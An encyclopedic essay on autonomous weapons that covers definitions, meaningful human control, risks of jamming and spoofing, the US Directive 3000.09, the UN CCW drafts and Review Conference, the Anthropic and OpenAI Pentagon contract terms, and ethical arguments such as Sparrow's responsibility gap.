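# Human control of autonomous weapons and keeping them out of enemy hands

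## Autonomous weapons, human control and control of access

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. Navies have used automatic guns of this sort against incoming missiles since about 1980, mostly in places with few civilians. Better sensors and image-recognition software are now widening the range of targets to include vehicles and potentially people on land.

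Governments, lawyers and campaigners demand that people keep control over autonomous weapons' use of force, and that enemies be unable to fool the weapons, take them over or turn them against their owners. States are already developing and using weapons that select their own targets. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining them. No treaty has followed so far. American and Russian opposition kept a UN conference in November 2026 from opening negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

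### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory systems

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on who picks the target. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if after activation it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships and that more than twenty other states have adopted. The legal scholar Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that during an engagement Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input.

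With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses an individual target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon carries out some of the remaining steps. For example, a soldier using the Javelin anti-tank missile locks its seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself to the target.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses image recognition to mark objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts to examine. It carries no weapons, and a person makes at least one decision between its output and any strike.

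The soldier with the Javelin knows which tank the missile will hit and roughly when, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know or choose the specific target, time or place, because the environment triggers the attack (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2020).

These boundaries are less firm than they look. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "select". Suppose an officer tells a drone to find enemy tanks, and it finds one. Sari points out that "selecting the target" might cover the officer's choice of tanks as a category, or only the drone's discovery of this tank, and that no authoritative source settles which.

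The US directive distinguishes specific groups of targets from classes of target. A weapon sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks can be semi-autonomous because the formation counts as a "specific target group". A model of tank does not count, because the weapon would have to find its own examples. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. He also said that the UN description depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had declined to adopt wording based on its designers' purpose. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on intended use. It includes homing missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. The same missile would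 be hard to call semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into an area of unknown traffic.

Diplomats also argued at length over the word "identify". In 2025 the UN group's draft referred to weapons that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, described the list of functions as one of the most debated issues of that September's session. A weapon must perform every listed function alone before the description applies, so a longer list could exclude more weapons. The chair later restored "identify" with a safeguard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN group's draft, a weapon does not fall outside the description merely because a person set the parameters of its targets.

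Landmines and decision-support systems are also hard to classify. The campaign group Article 36 notes in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that a landmine fits the description, since it strikes without anyone choosing the victim, although both that draft and the US directive exclude mines. The 2024 draft also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which was meant to address a real gap. If a decision-support system proposes a target and a person only confirms it, the attack is close to autonomous in practice, even though a human formally made the decision.

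### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each attack, as the Javelin gunner does. A human on the loop watches and can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead, like a crew that leaves Phalanx in automatic mode but is ready to halt it. With humans out of the loop, no one can intervene after activation, as with a drone that finds and attacks targets without a radio link.

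The US definition of autonomous weapons includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which have a person on the loop. American policy does not require a person to be in the loop. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "in the loop" never appears in the policy.

The loop positions are a poor measure of the quality of a decision. An officer might receive an outline on a map, a set of coordinates and a score of 92 per cent, with twenty seconds to answer and forty more proposals waiting. She is in the loop, but she cannot see why the software chose this building or who is inside, and she has no time to find out. If she approves every proposal, the force attacks the same buildings it would have attacked without her. Article 36 (2015) argued in a briefing to British members of parliament that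 control has to mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

People can also exert considerable control without approving individual shots. Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into limits on the weapon's use (which targets, how long, over what area), control of the surroundings (such as keeping civilians away) and supervision by an operator. Terms such as "in the loop" describe only supervision. A gun that can fire only at fast incoming objects, over open sea, for ten minutes is arguably under tighter control than strikes on the stream of buildings the officer approves, even if nobody approves the gun's individual shots.

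### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36 in April 2013. The British government had just assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had judged that going from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and that such firing could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked what the government's assurance was worth if both statements were true.

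A minister's speech to the House of Commons that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), shows how little unqualified "human control" might require. He said that some defensive systems could already run automatically, but that a person always set the parameters. Article 36 had argued before the speech that setting parameters cannot be enough on its own, because nobody would ever launch a weapon without setting some.

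The group Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The requirements apply to each individual attack, which may include several target objects. The group considers control no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of target, context and effects.

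In general terms, the standard means that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. How much is enough is still disputed, and so is the wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, still used "meaningful human control" in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN group's 2025 draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and US policy to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Boulanin and colleagues find that those who use the competing phrases agree that people need some control over force in specific attacks, but disagree about how and when they should exercise it.

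Some campaigners include the absence of meaningful human control in their definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control. An autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control by the American definition but not by this one. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about banning "autonomous weapons" while wanting the same rules for the same machine.

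### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Much of the argument over human control concerns three principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

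Their order matters for machines. Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so, as Sari argues, nobody can complete that assessment before verifying the target. A target's status can also change over time, though this is much less of a problem with tanks. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike.

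### Jamming, spoofing, hijacking and capture

Enemy interference can cause even a weapon under close human control to fail. Jamming blocks a radio or navigation signal, so the weapon loses information or contact, and its operators will often notice. Spoofing feeds the weapon false signals, images or identities that it processes as real. A drone whose satellite navigation is jammed cannot report its position, while a spoofed drone may report the wrong position and still appear to work normally.

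Hijacking means taking command of a weapon while it is in use. It differs from spoofing, which feeds a drone false information while the drone still follows its owner's orders. The methods can overlap, because an enemy may forge the owner's radio identity to take command.

Capturing a drone that lands intact in a field takes no electronic skill. The finder may reuse it or copy it, and a defence against reuse may not prevent copying. A lock that stops a captured drone from flying, for example, does not stop engineers from taking it apart and measuring it. The ICRC warns that armed groups as well as states may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons built to attack people.

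Recognising friends and obeying only authorised users are separate capabilities in a weapon, though they are easily confused. Recognition keeps the weapon from striking its own side. One method is identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query and reply by which a platform shows that it is friendly. Restricted command means that the weapon rejects orders from anyone without authority. Even with flawless command security, a drone can attack its owner's truck if its camera software mistakes the truck for an enemy vehicle. A drone that recognises every friendly truck might still accept an intruder's order to land behind enemy lines, where its captors could change which forces it treats as friendly.

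### An attack drone's mission

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. It has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives onto its target and explodes. Military doctrine divides such an attack into steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess the result. The table adds the preparation and marks where people can decide and where an enemy can interfere.

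| Stage | What a person can decide | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target: staff load a description of the launcher | Whether to attack launchers at all; how close a match the software needs; the area, time limit and number of strikes | Infiltrate a supplier or the planning computers; learn from a captured drone what the software looks for |
| Launch | Whether to launch now, given what is known about civilians in the area | Seize or sabotage drones before take-off |
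| Fly to the area | Whether to recall or redirect the drone, while the radio link works | Jam the link or the satellite navigation; spoof the drone's position; hijack it |
| Find and fix: the software reports a match and its location | Whether the match is believable, after checking the video and other intelligence | Hide the launchers; set out decoys |
| Track: the drone follows the lorry | Whether the situation has changed, for example because a bus has pulled up alongside | Break the line of sight; jam the video |
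| Target: commit to the attack | In the loop, approve or refuse; on the loop, stop it; out of the loop, nothing | Block the approval or the order to stop; falsify what the operator sees |
| Engage: the drone dives | Whether to abort, if the design allows it and seconds remain | Jam the order to abort; draw the drone aside with a decoy; shoot it down |
| Assess | Whether the strike worked and whether to send another | Recover an unexploded drone, then reuse or copy it |

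If the drone has no radio link, every human decision before impact falls in the first two rows. The officer who launches it has judged a type of vehicle, an area and a period of time. Forty minutes later, the software may match a lorry that nobody on the staff has seen. Lawyers disagree about whether the officer can meet the duty of verification before launch. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the user must complete verification by that point. Sari himself argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so it stays open until something has identified that object.

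Even if a drone has a link to its operator, somebody has to decide in advance what it does if the link fails. It might return, destroy itself or carry on and attack. If its makers have programmed it to carry on, a drone that normally waits for approval becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon as soon as the enemy jams it. An engineer or a commander will then have made the decision to let it attack before the flight.

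Spoofing causes a different problem, because the procedure can be followed correctly and the strike can still hit the wrong target. US policy requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or ask the operator for more input. That safeguard depends on an accurate reading of the drone's position. If an enemy has shifted that reading by five kilometres, the operator may see a lorry that resembles a launcher, shown on the map inside the permitted area, and approve a strike on it when it is actually in a village outside that area.

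## What treaties, laws and military directives require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An officer who launches one must still obey the law of armed conflict, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, whatever equipment they use.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.) Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, although American policy requires legal reviews.

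The detailed wording on human control and on security comes from weaker instruments. The main American text is a policy directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the UN text is not yet binding. Some of the most specific limits have appeared in contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies.

### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate". A commander could therefore exercise all the required judgement during planning, hours before the weapon finds a target. The central rule applies to the weapon's design, and separate clauses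 require the people who authorise or operate it to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

Other requirements are more definite. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. They must also report the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system. Since 2023, the technology and its data sources have also had to be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, connects this new clause with deep learning. This method, which is behind modern image recognition, took off in 2012 and often produces systems that people struggle to explain.

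The strictest procedure is the senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American military. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. For the first approval, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second, they must verify that the system and its training allow appropriate human judgement in practice, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

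Many weapons do not need these officials' approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at equipment, such as a Phalanx gun firing at missiles. Non-lethal devices that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt. No exemption for autonomous weapons covers human targets, so a weapon that picked out people by itself would need the senior officials' approval, which they are free to give.

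The drone that hunts rocket launchers is semi-autonomous, and does not need the review, if an operator selects a particular group of launchers and it attacks only those. If planners want it to search an area for any launcher of that model, it needs both approvals. A software update might be the only difference between the two versions. The directive requires a review when someone modifies an existing weapon to make it autonomous, and it forbids commanders in the field to use or modify a weapon in a way that needs approval unless they have it. But a lot depends on the first classification, which is based on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Under the directive, acquisition rules must require that each decision that a weapon is exempt be documented, but not that it be published.

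In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The text does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. This is arguably the weakest point in the procedure, because commanders would most want a new autonomous weapon in wartime.

### Security in the directive

The American directive is unusually explicit about enemy interference. Its definition of "failure" includes cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as software errors and human mistakes. Under this definition, a drone has failed if it attacks a village because an enemy altered its position reading, even if every component worked as intended. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such failures. The aim is to keep unintended attacks to an "acceptable"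 level while still letting the weapon do its job. According to the glossary, this does not mean that a weapon should avoid all risk by never engaging.

Weapons must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences of hitting the wrong target or of an outsider interfering with the weapon. Those that use AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must consider an enemy who adapts, and after a weapon enters use, the services must monitor for changes that would require new tests.

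The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) tied the safeguards to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which is broader because it includes an enemy who feeds a drone false coordinates without taking control of it. However, the 2023 version drops the older phrase, which named the outcome that most people fear from hijacking.

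The 2023 directive also dropped a rule that matters for jamming. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not, if it lost its radio link, select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Much of this rule survives indirectly, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need senior approval. But the Pentagon can now approve such a design, whereas the 2012 directive flatly prohibited it for this class of weapon.

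None of these clauses sets a measurable standard of security. For details, they refer engineers to other Pentagon instructions on cybersecurity and system safety. The directive doesn't specify how long a captured drone should resist attempts to extract its software, or explicitly require that a captured weapon be useless to its captors. It does require that the owner be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, so the designers have to prevent everyone else from reprogramming it the same way.

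The 2023 version appears to be still in force. Tan argued in July 2026 that its definitions needed an update, and no replacement had appeared publicly by early December. The organisation around it is changing faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The new offices could change how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive, even if its text stays the same.

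In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress required the secretary of defence to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive. The following year's act added periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029. Neither provision requires a minimum level of human control, and the Pentagon could abolish the senior review as long as it told the committees within 30 days.

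### The United Nations text

The UN text comes from a group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. The group works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. Its task from 2024 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would become law.

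The text changed a good deal in its last months. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists drafts from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report from July and a revision dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its final report. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The December draft is therefore a good guide to what states had discussed, but not proof of what they finally accepted.

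Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the change matters in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Its status is less clear under the new wording. In a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere checks it and the nearest drone attacks, the "weapon" may be a different set of machines each time. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that nobody bought as a weapon. The group's chair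 maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

Under the December draft, states may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering. They also may not use autonomous weapons against civilians, or where they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. Existing law already forbids all of this with any weapon. The ICRC nevertheless urged states to keep the clause on anticipating effects. That clause becomes more demanding when read with a later paragraph in the July draft on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A government that cannot predict what its software will attack would have trouble showing that it can limit the effects.

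The text's limits on targets became weaker. The December draft would have restricted use to "military objects". The ICRC wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, whose status is less likely to change before a strike. It regards the December clause as a version of that limit and reports that the July draft dropped it. The July draft also contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed clauses to fill both gaps, but Austria's account of the final week gives no sign that the text became stricter.

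The December draft sets no figures for its limits on duration, area and number of attacks. Under the draft, states should make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". They might restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. A navy that lets a gun fire for ten minutes over open sea would comply, and so might an army that lets drones search a province for two weeks, if it judged that it could foresee the effects.

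The clause on deactivation leaves a similar choice. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone with no radio link could satisfy the clause with a timer that disables it after an hour. The timer would limit the damage from a lost drone but would not let an officer call off an attack when a school bus appears. Another clause would keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the flight, without a person's intervention.

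In the last session, states also reopened the main phrase on human control. They debated replacing the December draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Neither version includes "meaningful". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original but could support the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The adopted report seems to follow the new order, since both the chair and Türkiye's delegate used it when describing the result.

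The December draft uses "should" for the measures that would put human control into practice (limits on scale, deactivation, fixed mission parameters). It also uses "should" for testing, training and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. "Must" and "prohibited" appear mostly where the draft restates existing law or deals with accountability, including a duty to investigate possible violations. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said on the day of adoption that every "must" reflects obligations a state already has, that the text creates no new ones, and that nothing in it requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

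### Hacking and spoofing in the UN texts

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven UN Guiding Principles on these weapons, which are clearer about enemy interference than the recent draft. Under the sixth, states that develop or acquire the weapons "should" consider physical security, safeguards such as cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorist groups will obtain the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. A government could consider spoofing, decide that protection costs too much, and still have followed the principle.

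The December 2025 draft has no equivalent clause. Testing under its provisions would reveal some weaknesses if the testers chose to simulate an attack, but the draft does not require them to. Its clause on mission parameters covers changes made by the system, but not those made by an intruder. The ICRC's August 2026 list of what to keep and what to add had no cybersecurity clause either, despite the ICRC's warning about armed groups. In his September summary of the adopted report, the chair mentioned measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life but did not mention protection against intruders.

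The omission probably arises because delegates to the CCW argue mainly about what a weapon's owner may do with it, and tend to leave the protection of the weapon to the owner's self-interest. But the deactivation clause involves both use and protection. If a commander can stop a weapon by radio, an enemy may try to block or forge that order, and a state could satisfy the draft with an off-switch that isn't protected against either.

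### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which gathers all 128 parties, endorse the elements and decide what to do next. The UN General Assembly had already urged the parties to finish the work "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of a draft resolution, but such resolutions cannot compel them to do so.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reported that the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was less enthusiastic. The group's new task goes further than its old one,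 since it will now draft an instrument rather than elements for one, but it still has to reach consensus with the same members.

The United States argued for non-binding norms and has preferred the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" to language about control. That phrase describes how a person behaves, and a person can behave well without being able to control the weapon. An officer could study the area, set sensible limits and launch in good faith, yet have no influence over what the weapon attacks an hour later.

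Russia wants the talks to continue but opposes new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that human control is important for complying with it. He added that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control for itself.

China's position is less clear. At the same meeting its delegate welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics. These included that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it expands its own abilities in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very few real weapons,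 and any state could avoid it by fitting an off-switch.

A large and varied group of states wants binding rules. In September 2025, 42 of them backed the draft as a basis for negotiations. They included major arms producers such as France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, as well as Pakistan, according to their joint paper, published by the United Nations (2025). A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which is a looser test than backing the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol.

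Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open. The United Kingdom's delegate praised the report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not call for a treaty. Under the consensus rule, seeking broad support gives the most reluctant states considerable influence over the result. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but Russia has already called moving to another forum counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers would also not bind the states most likely to build these weapons.

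### Contract limits: Anthropic and OpenAI

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, allow the American military to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had supplied the models on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

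Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work.

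Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different statute. These interim rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court ruled on how much human control a weapon needs.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later published part of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on what those rules require. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgement and lets senior officials approve weapons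 that select their own targets. If they approved one, it is hard to see what the clause would still forbid.

OpenAI pointed to other safeguards. It said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen it. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which keeps them off the weapon itself. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board and flies without a radio link, but it does less to prevent a connected drone from receiving its targets from a distant data centre.

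The two companies' terms differ mainly in who can relax them. Anthropic's exclusion would have held until Anthropic agreed to lift it. OpenAI's exclusion depends on rules that the Pentagon wrote and on how it interprets them, although OpenAI has some protection against later changes. A contract with either company binds only its parties, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

### Commitments and practice

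Texts like these are good evidence of what governments have agreed or refused to do. For instance, it is informative that a limit on targets was dropped between two drafts, even though neither draft was law. But the texts are poor evidence of what happens in a command post, where officers may approve whatever the software proposes even if the army has installed a clear display, trained its operators and written a time limit into every mission.

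The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, knew of no weapon that had gone through the American senior review by 2019, for example, seven years after the Pentagon created the process, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, every candidate had qualified for an exemption, or the reviews had taken place in secret. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through, a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual systems.

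## Moral and legal arguments about human control

Governments that disagree about a treaty often also disagree about why human control matters. Some supporters of human control think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Others mainly doubt that software can distinguish civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch made both arguments in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2014), saying that these weapons would cross a fundamental moral line and were "highly unlikely" to be capable of complying with the law of war.

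Tests can settle only whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law. If engineers built one that complied perfectly, the practical doubt would disappear, but the moral objection would be unchanged. Most arguments about human control combine moral premises with factual ones. Some also depend on how to interpret a treaty, which no experiment can decide.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge for the machine's attack. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

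1. A way of fighting is permissible only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

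The demand for a responsible person is a moral premise. Sparrow thinks we owe our enemies at least that someone answers for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible.

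The claims about programmers and commanders are partly factual, since they depend on how unpredictable the weapon is. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if one does. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a machine learns from experience and acts on its own reasons. Blaming its programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, but a machine that could suffer in the right way would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

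This argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow himself says existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A drone that compares lorries with a stored description of a rocket launcher is arguably much closer to artillery than to the aircraft Sparrow imagines.

Sparrow compares advanced autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear the blame. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent and is responsible for the results. The same should apply to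 an officer who deploys a machine that can't do the job competently.

I find this the best reply to Sparrow only when the officer could have known better, so Simpson and Müller need another argument for failures the officer could not have foreseen.

Simpson and Müller draw an analogy with engineering. A bridge has to meet a required degree of reliability, which they call its "tolerance level". If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Society accepts this because building a bridge that could survive anything would waste resources. Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon could also cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame, and that this doesn't make it impermissible. They think its permissibility depends on whether it redistributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design accordingly. Testers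 can measure a weapon's failure rate, but deciding how much risk civilians should bear requires a moral judgment.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a simpler answer, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, a "blank check". The relatives would then have someone to hold responsible. But even a volunteer might be punished for something they could not have prevented, which is the unfairness Sparrow wanted to avoid.

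Sparrow argues that requiring a person to approve each strike would avoid the gap in responsibility in the short to medium term. He doubts that this would last, because the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour removing the person. Human approval may not close the gap completely either. If a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, the question of who is responsible for the label remains.

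### Human dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if a general accepted responsibility in advance for whatever they did. These opponents think a person should die in war only if another person has considered the decision to kill. An autonomous weapon kills without anyone considering the particular victim, so on this view its use against people is wrong even if it never makes a mistake.

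In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He derives this duty from the human rights to life and due process, so he regards it as legal as well as moral.

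The South African lawyer Christof Heyns made a similar case as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. His 2013 report asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify these weapons, a point the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) stressed in its summary of the report. Heyns (2017) later argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that full autonomy should be forbidden even for weapons that clearly surpass human targeting and could save many lives. He maintained this despite conceding that human compliance with the law of war is "appallingly low".

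This argument is almost entirely moral. Its one factual premise, that nobody considers the individual victim, is true of many autonomous weapons by design. A test of accuracy could therefore neither support nor refute it.

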